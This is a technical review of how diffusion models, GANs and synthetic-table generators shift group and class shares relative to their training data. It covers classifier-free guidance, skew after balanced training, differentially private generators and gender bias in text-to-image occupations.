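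At a temperature of 1, an ordinary language model samples from the distribution it has learned, which may differ from that of its training data. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that the output of OLMo, an open language model, was less varied than its training text. Raising the temperature to about 1.9 raised one measure of variety to the level of the training text, but the output was of lower quality and its distribution still didn't match the data's. A higher temperature makes both good and bad unlikely continuations more common.

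### Guidance depends on the whole dataset

Guidance in diffusion models resembles a low temperature, but it does not follow the same rule. At each step, it adds an extra push to the score for the requested label:

guided score = score with label + w × (score with label − score without label).

Roos and colleagues found that the aligned share rose with guidance strength w (guidance is off at w = 0) on BFFHQ and on a two-digit version of Biased MNIST. The share was below the training share at low values of w and with few steps, and above it at high values of w.

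A common description holds that guidance samples from p(x | label)^γ × p(x)^(1 − γ), where γ = 1 + w. Suppose that all images in a group fit the label equally well. The odds of A against B are then

(odds within the class)^γ ÷ (odds in the whole dataset)^(γ − 1).

The second factor has no counterpart in the temperature rule. For a class that is 70% A, setting γ to 2 gives different results depending on how common A is in the dataset as a whole:

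| A's share of the whole dataset | A's share of the class with γ = 2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 85% | 49% |

The simple sharpening rule applies only in the first row. In the last row, A is a majority of the class but is less common there than elsewhere, so guidance reduces its share.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found this kind of dependence on digits coloured red or green. In the training data, the share of red images ranged from 20% to 80% across digits and was 50% overall. Without guidance, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about 2 percentage points. As guidance increased, the red share rose for digits where it was already high and fell for those where it was low. The turning point was a red share of 45%, close to the 50% the formula predicts. About two thirds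 of the change occurred between the two lowest guidance settings, so even mild guidance can change a share considerably.

The team also steered a single diffusion model with separate classifiers, an older form of guidance. One classifier was trained on the original digits and the other on a set with the colour shares reversed. They moved the colour shares of the generated digits in opposite directions, so the direction of the shift came from the guidance and not from the diffusion model's own majority.

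Strong guidance produced a more extreme reversal on the ten-digit version of Biased MNIST. Every digit had its usual colour in 90% of the training images, but at w = 12 only digits 0 to 5 kept theirs reliably. Grey, the usual colour of 9, disappeared. Roos and colleagues explain that guidance pushes images away from the average of the whole dataset, which is grey, and towards the most saturated colours. They used two digits for their main guidance tests to avoid this problem.

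Even the formula with both factors only approximates guided sampling. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) gives a counterexample in which the label selects one of two well-separated clusters. The formula leaves the selected cluster almost unchanged, but neither a deterministic nor a noisy guided sampler produced that result. At high noise the clusters overlap, so guidance alters a sample's path before it reaches the cluster.

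Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved a simplified case exactly in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. The images with the requested label form several bell curves, while the model without a label uses a single bell curve centred between them. The researchers argue that this setup reflects practice, because models usually generate poorer images without a label.

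For a class split 70/30 between two well-separated groups, the theorem predicts that guidance produces fewer samples from the minority group, B. Without guidance, a sample becomes a B if its starting noise is below −0.52. Guidance lowers that boundary to −0.52 × √γ.

| γ | A's share by the power formula | A's share by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% |
| 4 | 97% | 85% |
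| 8 | 99.9% | 93% |

Guidance still amplifies the majority in this case, but much less than the power formula predicts. It also reduces the variety of the output, as truncation does in GANs, since the theorem predicts that samples will concentrate around the image generated from zero starting noise.

### Which setting shows what the model has learned

Roos and colleagues suggest that the majority share in the distribution the network has learned is the one that an exact solution of the deterministic sampling equation would give. Sampling with a very large number of steps should approach that share.

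Even with many sampling steps, the majority share can depend on the churn. Deterministic and noisy samplers give the same distribution when the score is perfect, but they can approach different ones when it is learned. On Biased MNIST, the aligned share rose with churn, and with few steps it was below 90% even at high churn. The deterministic share hardly depended on the number of steps, so these trends imply that it was below 90% at every number of steps. By the paper's criterion, the network had learned a weaker skew than its training data contained, and the added noise produced the amplification.

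The 2022 paper adds noise because it can correct errors from earlier steps, and notes that deterministic sampling tends to give worse images, so the deterministic result is not necessarily better. A fair test would compare the shares with and without added noise, with guidance off and several hundred steps. If the shares agree, they probably reflect the network, but if they differ, the learned score is not the exact score of any single distribution, and a group's share depends on the sampler as well as the network.

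## Skew that appears after training on balanced data

A balanced dataset has no majority to amplify, so any skew in the output of a model trained on it must come from the network, the sampler, the classifier that counts the images, or chance. Training on balanced data is therefore a control for experiments on skewed data. If a model produces a 60/40 split after training on 50/50 data, and an 80/20 split after training on 70/30 data, the second shift may also be unrelated to which group was larger.

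### Ten equal classes of photographs

GANs trained on balanced digits can produce imbalanced output, and Khilar found a milder skew in diffusion models. Khilar tested two published unconditional models, EDM (2022) and DDPM (2020). Both were trained on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 small training photographs are split equally among ten classes. A separate classifier, 98.4% accurate on real photographs, assigned the generated images to classes.

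| Class | EDM, deterministic, 18 steps | EDM, noisy, 256 steps | DDPM, noisy, 256 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 11.0% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Automobile | 10.9% | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Bird | 8.6% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Cat | 10.3% | 9.1% | 14.2% |
| Deer | 8.5% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Dog | 8.3% | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| Frog | 10.4% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Horse | 11.5% | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Ship | 10.7% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Truck | 9.6% | 11.9% | 12.1% |

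The columns are based on 10,000, 2,000 and 3,000 images, so if a class's true share were 10%, its measured share would usually fall within 0.6, 1.3 and 1.1 points of that, respectively. Birds and deer are underrepresented in all three columns. Horses are overrepresented in EDM's output but slightly underrepresented in DDPM's, so the training photographs alone do not determine which classes are overrepresented.

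Khilar summarises the skew as the average of |ln(generated share ÷ expected share)| over the ten classes. A class at 13% instead of 10% contributes 0.26, and one at 7% contributes 0.36. Even a perfect model would score above zero because of sampling noise.

| EDM sampler | Images | Imbalance | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, 18 steps | 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.024 |
| Noisy, 256 steps, half precision | 2,500–3,500 | 0.12–0.15 | 0.040–0.048 |
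| Noisy, 256 steps, full precision | 2,000 | 0.171 | 0.054 |
| Noisy, 512 steps | 1,500 | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Noisy, 1,024 steps | 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.076 |

From these figures, Khilar estimates that the network gets a typical class share wrong by 10–15%, and that the coarse 256-step sampler roughly doubles the imbalance. In the table, the 256-step imbalances are only 1.3 to 1.8 times the deterministic one. The published shares from Khilar's largest run, of 14,500 images counted with a different classifier, give an imbalance of 0.18, about twice the deterministic sampler's 0.09.

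The effect of the number of steps is less certain, because the deterministic sampler also adds no noise. The fall from 0.171 at 256 steps to 0.132 at 512 is within the sampling error of about ±0.07 for the difference. In the conditional models of Roos and colleagues, fewer steps weakened a skew.

DDPM's imbalance was 0.29, about twice that of EDM with a similar sampler. Khilar ran DDPM only with the 256-step sampler, converting its noise levels to do so, so the result does not separate the network's error from the sampler's.

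The classes that EDM overproduced tended to have more varied pixels, with a correlation of 0.5. Khilar notes that this fits the theory in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, in which class variance strongly affects what a network learns first. But the theory does not predict each class's share of the generated images. The correlation is also uncertain, because with ten classes its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9.

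### Restarting half-finished images

To find out when an image's class is settled, Khilar paused image generation partway and completed each image 12 times with different random noise. If 11 of the 12 results are horses, the unfinished image was already nearly certain to become a horse. If the results include several classes, its class was not yet settled. The method needs a sampler that adds fresh noise, because a deterministic one would complete an unfinished image the same way every time.

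Khilar paused the generation of 320 EDM images at 12 noise levels each and ran 46,080 completions from those points. Noise starts at level 80 and falls as the image forms. The choice between vehicle and animal was typically settled by level 2.4, and the exact class by 1.1. A classifier trained on noisy photographs began to detect the class imbalance between levels 2.4 and 1.6. At level 2 it identifies fewer than half of real photographs correctly, so the imbalance may begin earlier.

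Khilar also tested whether EDM's wrong class shares were the only error in how it separates the classes. As noise falls, the images of two classes separate into two groups, and the split is lopsided if the classes differ in size. Across pairs of classes, the lopsidedness in EDM's images barely correlated with that in real photographs (0.11). Reweighting the real photographs to match EDM's class shares raised the correlation to 0.97, about the same as between two halves of the real data.

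This suggests that EDM's main error in choosing classes is how often it generates each one. Even after the same reweighting, however, DDPM's classes separated at noise levels about 20% lower than those of the real photographs.

### How small errors create a skew

A small error in the score can change the class shares. When Khilar multiplied EDM's learned score by 0.995 at every step, the imbalance rose from 0.13 to 0.20, while FID worsened only from 12.9 to 13.7. A factor of 0.95 raised the imbalance to 0.39 and FID to 25.4.

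Too little training also produced a skew. Khilar trained small networks on pairs of MNIST digits, with three training runs per pair. After 20 passes through the data, the networks trained on 0s and 1s generated too many 0s, by 21 percentage points with a deterministic sampler and 10 points with a noisy one. The deterministic results had a standard deviation of only 3 points across runs, so the skew was consistent across random starting points. Networks trained on 0s and 8s generated too few 0s, by about 8 points, so the skew depended on the pair.

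For 0s and 1s, the corresponding bias in the learned score disappeared after 80 passes. To locate the error, Khilar replaced the part of the score that moves an image between the two digits with values calculated from real data. Correcting the score in any single range of noise levels removed only part of the skew, which suggests that the skew builds up throughout generation.

### Two ways to restore equal shares

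The simplest remedy is to use a model that accepts class labels and request each class equally often. Khilar did this with a conditional version of EDM, and the imbalance among 4,000 images was 0.016, lower than the 0.04 expected from random sampling, because requesting fixed numbers removes most of the randomness. The remedy requires a labelled training set and a different network.

The other remedy keeps the unconditional network and steers its sampler. At each step, a classifier estimates the probability P(c | x) that the noisy image x belongs to each class c. These estimates give a weight

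w(x) = sum over c of P(c | x) × (generated share of c ÷ training share of c).

The weight w(x) is above 1 for images likely to end up in overproduced classes. To match the training shares, the sampler subtracts the gradient of ln w(x) from the score, which pushes images towards underproduced classes. For example, if an unfinished image could equally become a horse or a deer, the sampler pushes it towards the deer. A second round of steering raises the targets for classes that remained too rare after the first.

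| Steering of EDM | Imbalance by steering classifier | Imbalance by separate classifier | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.134 | 0.119 | 12.93 |
| One round | 0.093 | 0.107 | 12.95 |
| Two rounds | 0.051 | 0.074 | 12.98 |

Each row is based on 2,500 images, for which noise alone would give an imbalance of about 0.048. Two rounds of steering removed all measurable imbalance according to the classifier used for steering. The separate classifier is the fairer test, because steering can exploit the steering classifier's mistakes. It still labeled 11.8% of the images as horses and 8.8% as deer.

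Khilar reports no loss of image quality from either remedy, and steering left FID almost unchanged. Changing the sampler may reduce the imbalance with less compute. EDM's standard deterministic sampler brought it to 0.095 with 35 network evaluations per image, far fewer than the 256-step sampler needs.

### Balanced face datasets

In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023), Perera and Patel reported skew after training on balanced face data. They trained diffusion models and StyleGAN2-ADA on balanced subsets of 300 to 10,000 photographs from FFHQ and from the Black and white faces in FairFace. Later that year, in *Gaussian Harmony*, Pal, Kannan and colleagues repeated the test with other diffusion models and all of FairFace's racial groups, which they combined into white, Black and "other".

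The table shows which group gained share in the diffusion models' output. For the balanced data, both papers plot the shares and describe the direction of each shift.

| Study | Dataset and attribute | Full dataset | Balanced subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perera and Patel | FFHQ, gender | Women (55.3% to 58%) | Varied with subset size |
| Perera and Patel | FairFace, gender | Men (51.4% to 54%) | Women |
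| Perera and Patel | FairFace, race | White (57.5% to 66%) | White |
| Pal and colleagues | FFHQ, gender | Women | Women |
| Pal and colleagues | FairFace, gender | Men | Men |
| Pal and colleagues | FairFace, race | White | White |

White faces gained share even when the training data had equal numbers of Black and white faces, which weakens the case that their rise in the full Black and white subset was amplification of the majority. Perera and Patel call this bias "extreme" with 5,000 and 10,000 training photographs. A bias toward white faces that multiplied their odds by 1.44 would explain the whole rise in the full subset, and would give 59% white faces from balanced data.

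White faces make up about a fifth of the full FairFace dataset, while "other" combines five of the seven racial groups. The model that Pal and colleagues trained produced more white faces, whereas a model that amplified the majority would have produced more "other" faces.

These balanced runs are imperfect controls because the diffusion models produced poor images. For the two largest race-balanced subsets, their FID scores were 89 to 106, compared with 17 to 28 for StyleGAN2-ADA. The race classifier may make many more errors on such poor images. StyleGAN2-ADA's racial shares stayed close to 50/50 at every subset size, so the photographs and the classifier do not create the skew by themselves when the generated images are clear.

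When seven age bands were equally common in training, StyleGAN2-ADA underproduced people aged 11–20 and over 60 at all five subset sizes. With the smallest subsets, the diffusion models often copied training photographs, but they copied some more often than others. A model trained on balanced data can therefore produce skewed output even if it only copies.

The gender results are less consistent. Perera and Patel's models trained on FFHQ generated more women than men with 300 and 10,000 training photographs, more men with 1,000, and a more even split with 700 and 5,000. With balanced FairFace data, their models generated more women, while Pal and colleagues' model generated more men. The two studies used different networks and different parts of FairFace, and neither reports repeated training runs, which could show whether the skew is stable or due to chance.

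Pal and colleagues describe the skew from balanced data as amplification and suggest that its direction depends on the gender distribution of the training data. Neither claim fits a 50/50 dataset, which has no gender imbalance. To reduce the skew, they sort half-finished images into clusters and generate equal numbers from each. In *GAMMA-FACE*, Pal, Kannan and colleagues later added images made this way to the training data of face classifiers and reported less biased results.

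### Separating a preference from amplification

A preference for one group can look just like amplification if that group is always the majority. Suppose a model trained on 70% group A generates 80% As. It may amplify whichever group is larger, prefer A regardless of the split, or do both. A simple formula describes all three cases:

ln(g/(1 − g)) = k × ln(t/(1 − t)) + b,

where t is A's training share and g its generated share. A value of k above 1 means that the model amplifies the majority, and a positive b means that it prefers A. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the other splits. The last column gives b half the value it has in the column before.

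| Training share of A | Amplification only | Preference for A only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% | 57% |
| 30% | 20% | 42% | 30% |

The 70/30 experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but adding 50/50 and 30/70 splits can. The balanced split measures the preference directly, and the reversed split shows whether the other group also gains when it is the majority. The reversed split could be misleading on its own, because in the last column the two effects cancel and the model appears to reproduce its training data.

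In Khilar's results, EDM with the deterministic sampler generated 11.5% horses and 8.5% deer after training on equal numbers of each. If a model trained only on these two classes had the same preference, a dataset with 70% horses would yield 76% horses, even if the model did not amplify the imbalance. A dataset with 70% deer would yield about 63% deer, which would look as if the model had reduced the imbalance.

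Maluleke and colleagues already used this design in their mirrored FairFace splits. They distinguish "symmetric" bias, which enlarges an imbalance whichever group is larger, from "asymmetric" bias, which affects groups differently. Their 20/80 and 80/20 results give a k of about 0.95 (95% interval roughly ±0.1) and show almost no preference for either race.

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) compares small diffusion models trained on 10,000 points from two classes, split 1:1 or 99:1. In the 99:1 model, some points generated for the rare class drifted towards the common class. This did not happen in the balanced model, so the imbalance contributed to the drift. A 1:99 split would still be needed to show that the drift reverses when the other class is the majority.

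All three training sets should be the same size and use the same network, training time, sampler and classifier. Perera and Patel's balanced subsets had at most 10,000 photographs, while their full FairFace subset had 28,760, so they differed in size as well as balance. Each set also needs several training runs.

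## Synthetic tables and differential privacy

A synthetic table imitates a real one, such as a bank's loan records. When one column records the group, counting rows in each table gives the group's share of the training data and of the generated data. This requires no attribute classifier, whose errors could shift either share, and leaves no ambiguous cases to guess at or exclude. Generating enough rows to make sampling error negligible takes little compute.

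A generator can match the share of each class and still produce unrealistic rows. For example, it could attach the right number of "defaulted" labels to rows at random and lose everything that distinguishes borrowers who default.

As with labelled image models, a group's share of the output is informative only if the model generates the group label itself. *On the Usefulness of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Manousakas and Aydöre, 2023) describes conditional versions of two table generators, CTGAN and TVAE, which learn to generate only the other columns for a class the user requests. The ordinary versions generate the class along with the other columns.

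### Class shares in six financial datasets

In *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared four generators on six public datasets of 1,000 to 150,000 rows. One was the Gaussian copula, a classical statistical method that models the columns with a multivariate bell curve. The others were TabDiff, a diffusion model; CTGAN, a GAN; and TVAE, a variational autoencoder. The team trained each generator three times per dataset and averaged the minority class's share of the output.

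| Dataset | Real minority share | Copula | TabDiff | CTGAN | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 23.9% | 24.1% | 22.8% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Bank customer churn | 20.3% | 21.0% | 21.7% | 30.5% | 13.4% |
| Bank marketing | 11.6% | 11.7% | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.0% |
| Credit card default | 22.1% | 21.9% | 20.3% | 32.1% | 14.6% |
| German credit | 30.0% | 30.2% | 27.1% | 30.8% | 12.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6.68% | 6.68% | 6.32% | 33.0% | 1.86% |

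The copula's accuracy is unsurprising, because it stores the class ratio directly as the mean of a two-valued column. TabDiff slightly amplified the majority on five datasets, but the minority never lost more than a tenth of its share. TVAE amplified the majority much more on most datasets, and the minority lost over half its share on two of them. Zuo and colleagues describe TVAE as consistently underrepresenting the minority, but it overrepresented the minority in the bank marketing data.

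CTGAN reduced the imbalance on every dataset, probably because of how it trains. At each step it picks a column and a value at random, and the generator must produce a row with that value. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) explains that CTGAN draws the value according to the logarithm of its frequency, so rare values come up more often than they do in the data. In Give Me Some Credit, about 8,000 of the 120,000 training rows belong to the minority. The logarithms of the two class counts are 9.0 and 11.6, so when CTGAN picks the class column, it picks the minority about 44% of the time, compared with the minority's 7% share of the rows. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the trained generator does not fully compensate for this oversampling.

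A modified CTGAN that the team built for private data supports this explanation. It takes each condition from a randomly chosen real row, so values appear as conditions as often as they do in the data. Without privacy noise, the minority class made up 11.9% of its synthetic version of Give Me Some Credit, compared with 33.0% for CTGAN, and it came closer than CTGAN to the real share on five of the six datasets. But it also differs from CTGAN in other ways, which may have contributed to these results. The team trained a version that changed only the frequency of the conditions, but reported only the accuracy of classifiers trained on its output, not its class shares.

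A correct minority share does not guarantee that a synthetic table is useful for training. In the same kind of accuracy test, classifiers trained on the copula's tables scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on real data, where 0.5 is chance. On Give Me Some Credit, a classifier trained on TVAE's output scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for one trained on the real table, even though TVAE had cut the minority's share by almost three quarters.

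### Private versions that lost the minority

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) define differential privacy in *Where to Intervene?* as a guarantee that changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. The parameter ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger privacy but requires more random noise.

Zuo and colleagues built private versions of CTGAN and TVAE and trained them at three privacy levels, as well as without noise. The private TVAE almost eliminated the minority from five of the six datasets:

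| Dataset | Real minority share | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 23.9% | 3.09% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 11.8% |
| Bank customer churn | 20.3% | 0.34% | 0% | 0% | 14.6% |
| Bank marketing | 11.6% | 0.37% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| Credit card default | 22.1% | 1.35% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 8.94% |
| German credit | 30.0% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 6.58% | 3.32% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6.68% | 0.64% | 0.02% | 0.15% | 2.75% |

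Noise cannot be the only cause, because the minority lost share on all six datasets even without it. The private version also sorts numerical columns into coarser bins, which may contribute. More noise did not always increase the loss. Among the three private settings, the minority's share was largest on every dataset at ε = 1, the noisiest setting. Very noisy training may make the output closer to random, which would give a rare class more rows than a model that produces mostly majority rows.

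The minority share in the private CTGAN's output was usually within a few percentage points of the real share. The exception was the German credit dataset, where it was 32.9%, 3.5% and 19.0% at ε = 1, 5 and 10. That dataset had only 800 training rows, so individual runs may have varied widely, but the paper reports only averages.

### The same generators on balanced tables

Zuo and colleagues then removed majority rows until the classes were equal, and trained every generator once on each smaller table. They report in the main text that all generators stayed close to 50/50, but the appendix shows only 49 of the 72 combinations of dataset, generator and privacy level within five percentage points of an even split.

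| Generator | Range of shares across the datasets |
|---|---|
| Copula | 48.8–49.8% |
| TabDiff | 42.7–49.1% |
| CTGAN | 36.1–49.8% |
| TVAE | 43.6–49.8% |
| Private CTGAN, all settings | 27.6–49.9% |
| Private TVAE, all settings | 15.6–49.9% |

Sampling error could explain some of the smaller gaps, but not a share of 27.6%. The balanced German credit table has about 480 rows, and a synthetic table of that size would have a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points.

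None of the 72 shares is above 50%. If they all referred to the original minority class, some should have exceeded 50% by chance. The appendix therefore probably gives the share of whichever class came out smaller, in which case it doesn't show which class gained.

Balanced training prevented the complete loss of a class, and even the private TVAE gave each class at least 15.6%. The ordinary TVAE's results suggest amplification rather than a fixed bias toward one class. On German credit, it cut a 30% minority to 12.7%, but after balanced training it split the classes 49.4 to 50.6. The balanced tables were smaller, though, and results from a single run could be due to chance. Training on a table where the original minority class is the majority would test this more directly.

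### How noisy counts even out the groups

In the earlier *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) found that private generators can shift shares in either direction. They tested three generators, each without privacy and at five levels of ε from 0.01 to 100. They trained each generator ten times per setting and drew ten tables from each trained model. People with high incomes made up 24% of their census data, and stays of a week or longer made up 19.5% of their Texas hospital data. In separate tests, they set the smaller sex's share to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%.

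| Generator | Where it adds noise | What happened to the imbalance as privacy became stronger |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | Counts of rows | It shrank |
| PATE-GAN | Votes of several discriminators | It usually grew |
| DP-WGAN | Updates to a discriminator | It stayed about the same for ε above 0.1, then became erratic |

The paper plots the generated shares without listing their values, but some losses are clear from the plots. PATE-GAN barely generated the smaller sex when that sex made up 1% or 5% of the census training data, or up to 10% of the hospital training data. The only exception was at ε = 0.01. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (2024) notes that stronger privacy can worsen imbalance, which fits the results for PATE-GAN but not for PrivBayes.

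PrivBayes counts how many rows have each combination of values in a few related columns, then generates new rows from those counts. To protect individuals, it adds random noise to every count, sets any negative result to zero, and rescales the counts into probabilities. Ganev and colleagues attribute the flattening to the removal of negative counts. The noise is equally likely to raise or lower a count, but a count of 2 can fall by at most 2 and can rise by much more.

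For the Laplace noise that PrivBayes uses, setting negative counts to zero raises the average of a count c to

c + (b/2) × e^(−c/b),

where b is the typical size of the noise. The added amount is largest for small counts. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and each of two groups is spread evenly over 50 combinations of values. A 30% minority then has 6 rows per combination and the majority has 14. The next table shows the minority's approximate share after the noise.

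| Typical noise b | 30% minority becomes | 10% minority becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rows | 30% | 12% |
| 20 rows | 41% | 33% |
| 200 rows | 49% | 48% |

Stronger privacy requires a larger b, which brings the groups closer to an even split. The smaller minority gains more, as Ganev and colleagues also found. With heavy noise, each group's share approaches its share of the combinations, so the split approaches 50/50 here only because each group has 50 combinations. Adding noise of 20 rows to the two group totals, 700 and 300, would hardly change the split on average, because neither total is likely to fall below zero.

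### How voting can suppress a small group

PATE-GAN replaces a GAN's single discriminator with several "teachers" and a "student". Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) set out the procedure in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, an audit of six public versions of the software:

1. Each teacher learns to tell real rows from generated ones, using its own separate part of the real data.
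2. The teachers vote "real" or "fake" on newly generated rows.
3. PATE-GAN adds noise to the vote totals and keeps only the winning label.
4. The student learns from the generated rows and these labels, without ever seeing a real row.
5. The generator learns to produce rows that the student accepts as real.

A small group can be put at a disadvantage at several of these steps. If a table has 50 rows from group B and there are ten teachers, each teacher is trained on only about five of them and may wrongly reject realistic records from that group. The vote can widen the gap between groups. If each of 11 teachers independently accepts a realistic record with a probability of 70% for group A and 40% for group B, a majority accepts 92% of the realistic A records but only 25% of the realistic B records, even without noise.

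The student cannot correct this error, because it is trained only on generated rows. If the generator stops producing Bs, there are none to vote on, and nothing in the student's training data shows that they are missing. An ordinary discriminator would still be trained on real Bs.

The effect of the noise is less certain. Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021) studied similar voting in classifiers in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*. Their formula implies that noise with a standard deviation of 50 votes would overturn a unanimous decision by 150 teachers 1.7% of the time, and a lead of 30 votes 34% of the time. Votes on a poorly learned group are more likely to be close, so noise would overturn them more often. But it can turn "fake" into "real" as well as the reverse, so it doesn't necessarily favour the majority. That may be why the smaller sex reappeared at ε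 = 0.01, where noise should overwhelm the votes.

A group can disappear from synthetic data without any privacy noise. Ganev and colleagues cut the 8s in a set of handwritten digits to a tenth of the largest class, about 1% of the images, and PATE-GAN generated none, even with privacy turned off. They suggest that the teacher discriminators did not classify any 8s as real. Ordinary mode dropping could also have caused this.

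The 2024 audit gives another reason to doubt the voting explanation. Two of the six versions, including the developers' first release, have a single discriminator and no voting. In a third, a bug trains every teacher on the same part of the data. If the 2022 results came from a version without voting, they need another explanation. Recording the teachers' votes separately for each group would test the mechanism directly.

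The first release also expects the user to supply the class shares, which it then matches exactly. The audit tested this option on card transactions, of which only 0.17% were fraudulent. Classifiers trained on the synthetic data scored 0.5, no better than chance, when the shares were not supplied, and 0.88 when they were. Because the correct share comes from the supplied numbers, it is not evidence that PATE-GAN can learn a class's share. Supplying exact counts also weakens the privacy guarantee.

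### Counting the groups first

In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) tested PrivBayes and AIM, which Angelozzi and Arcolezi describe as the leading private generator for tables. They measured how accurately the generators reproduced each group's rows instead of counting them, so their study does not repeat the 2022 comparison.

They did use a method that avoids flattening group shares. It counts each group directly, adds noise to those totals using 1% of the privacy budget, and trains a separate generator for each group. At ε = 1, the noise changes each total by about 100 people on average. The training data came from about 390,000 American census records, including roughly 18,000 Black men, so the noise would change their share by about 0.03 percentage points.

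Even when the groups' shares were correct, the synthetic data was more accurate for some groups than for others. Andrey and colleagues compared how often pairs of values occurred together in the real and synthetic tables. The figures below give the average percentage of a group's rows that would have to change for a pair of columns to match between the two tables.

| AIM setting | White men | Black men |
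|---|---|---|
| One model, ε = 1 | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| One model, no privacy noise | 3.2% | 12.0% |
| Separate models, ε = 1 | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Separate models, no privacy noise | 1.6% | 3.0% |

Without noise, separate models removed most of the gap, which suggests the single model fit the relationships between columns mainly to the white majority. At ε = 1, separate models helped little, because the same noise distorts a small group's counts proportionally more.

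## Text-to-image models and the choice of baseline

For models that generate synthetic tables, researchers can calculate a group's share of the training data by counting rows. That share is harder to measure for text-to-image models. If a user asks for photos of a pilot and 35% of the results show women, whether the model reproduced or amplified the imbalance in its training data depends on which training images count as photos of pilots. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of web images with captions but no labels for occupation or gender.

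Researchers have used three substitutes for the missing training share: labour statistics, training images that look like the prompt, and training images whose captions contain the prompt's words. The choice can reverse the conclusion about whether a model amplifies imbalance. In the table below, the 2023 US workforce figures come from *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), and the other two columns come from *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. The last column is for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the prompt "A photo of the face of a/an" followed by the occupation.

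| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Women in training images with the occupation in the caption | Women in generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 4% | 17.6% | 1.6% |
| Pilot | 9% | 30.4% | 34.7% |
| CEO | 31% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Scientist | 48% | 33.4% | 25.7% |
| Teacher | 74% | 63.0% | 75.8% |

Women's share of the model's output is close to their share of the workforce for mechanics and teachers, but almost four times their share for pilots. Compared with the captioned training images, women's share of the output is close for pilots, nine tenths lower for mechanics, and 13 points higher for teachers, who were already mostly women in those images. For scientists, women's share of the output is 22 points below their share of the workforce, and about 15 of those points are already present in the captioned training images.

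### Labour statistics

The best-known claim of amplification uses the first baseline. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues generated 100 Stable Diffusion images for each of ten occupations and compared them with US labour statistics for 2021. They counted 99% of the generated software developers as white, against 56% of those in the workforce, and every generated nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as female.

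Not all of Bianchi and colleagues' findings show the majority growing in the generated images. A larger share of cooks than of chefs identify as white, yet most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. The researchers interpret this as a link between whiteness and prestige. The image labels came from CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match, and Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to read prompts. Any link CLIP makes between a job and a gender could therefore affect both the images and their labels.

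Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested five newer models on a much larger scale. With each model, they generated 200 images for each of 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations. They discarded images with no recognisable gender or with both men and women, which left 2.29 million. They compared the results for 365 occupations with US workforce figures, in which men are the majority in 187 occupations and women in 178.

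The paper gives its results as percentages of all 365 occupations. Dividing by the size of each group shows how often each kind of majority grew:

| Model | Male majorities that grew | Female majorities that grew |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

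In the remaining occupations, the majority shrank. A model that only amplified majorities would have similar rates in both columns, while one that was only biased toward men would enlarge male majorities and shrink female ones. The two Flux models show signs of both patterns, and the results for the two Medium models look more like a bias toward men. According to the paper's text, the Stable Diffusion models more often shrank female majorities, but 3.5 Large enlarged 94 of them and shrank 84. The count also weights a gain of half a point the same as a gain of 40.

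Women appeared in about 88% of the baby-care images and 3% of the lawn-mowing ones. Girrbach and colleagues suspect amplification here too, but they could not measure it because they lacked suitable statistics on who does these tasks.

Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with 100 images per occupation and model. On average, women's share of the images was lower than their share of the workforce by 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 28 in version 2.1, 31 in SDXL and 20 in version 3 Medium.

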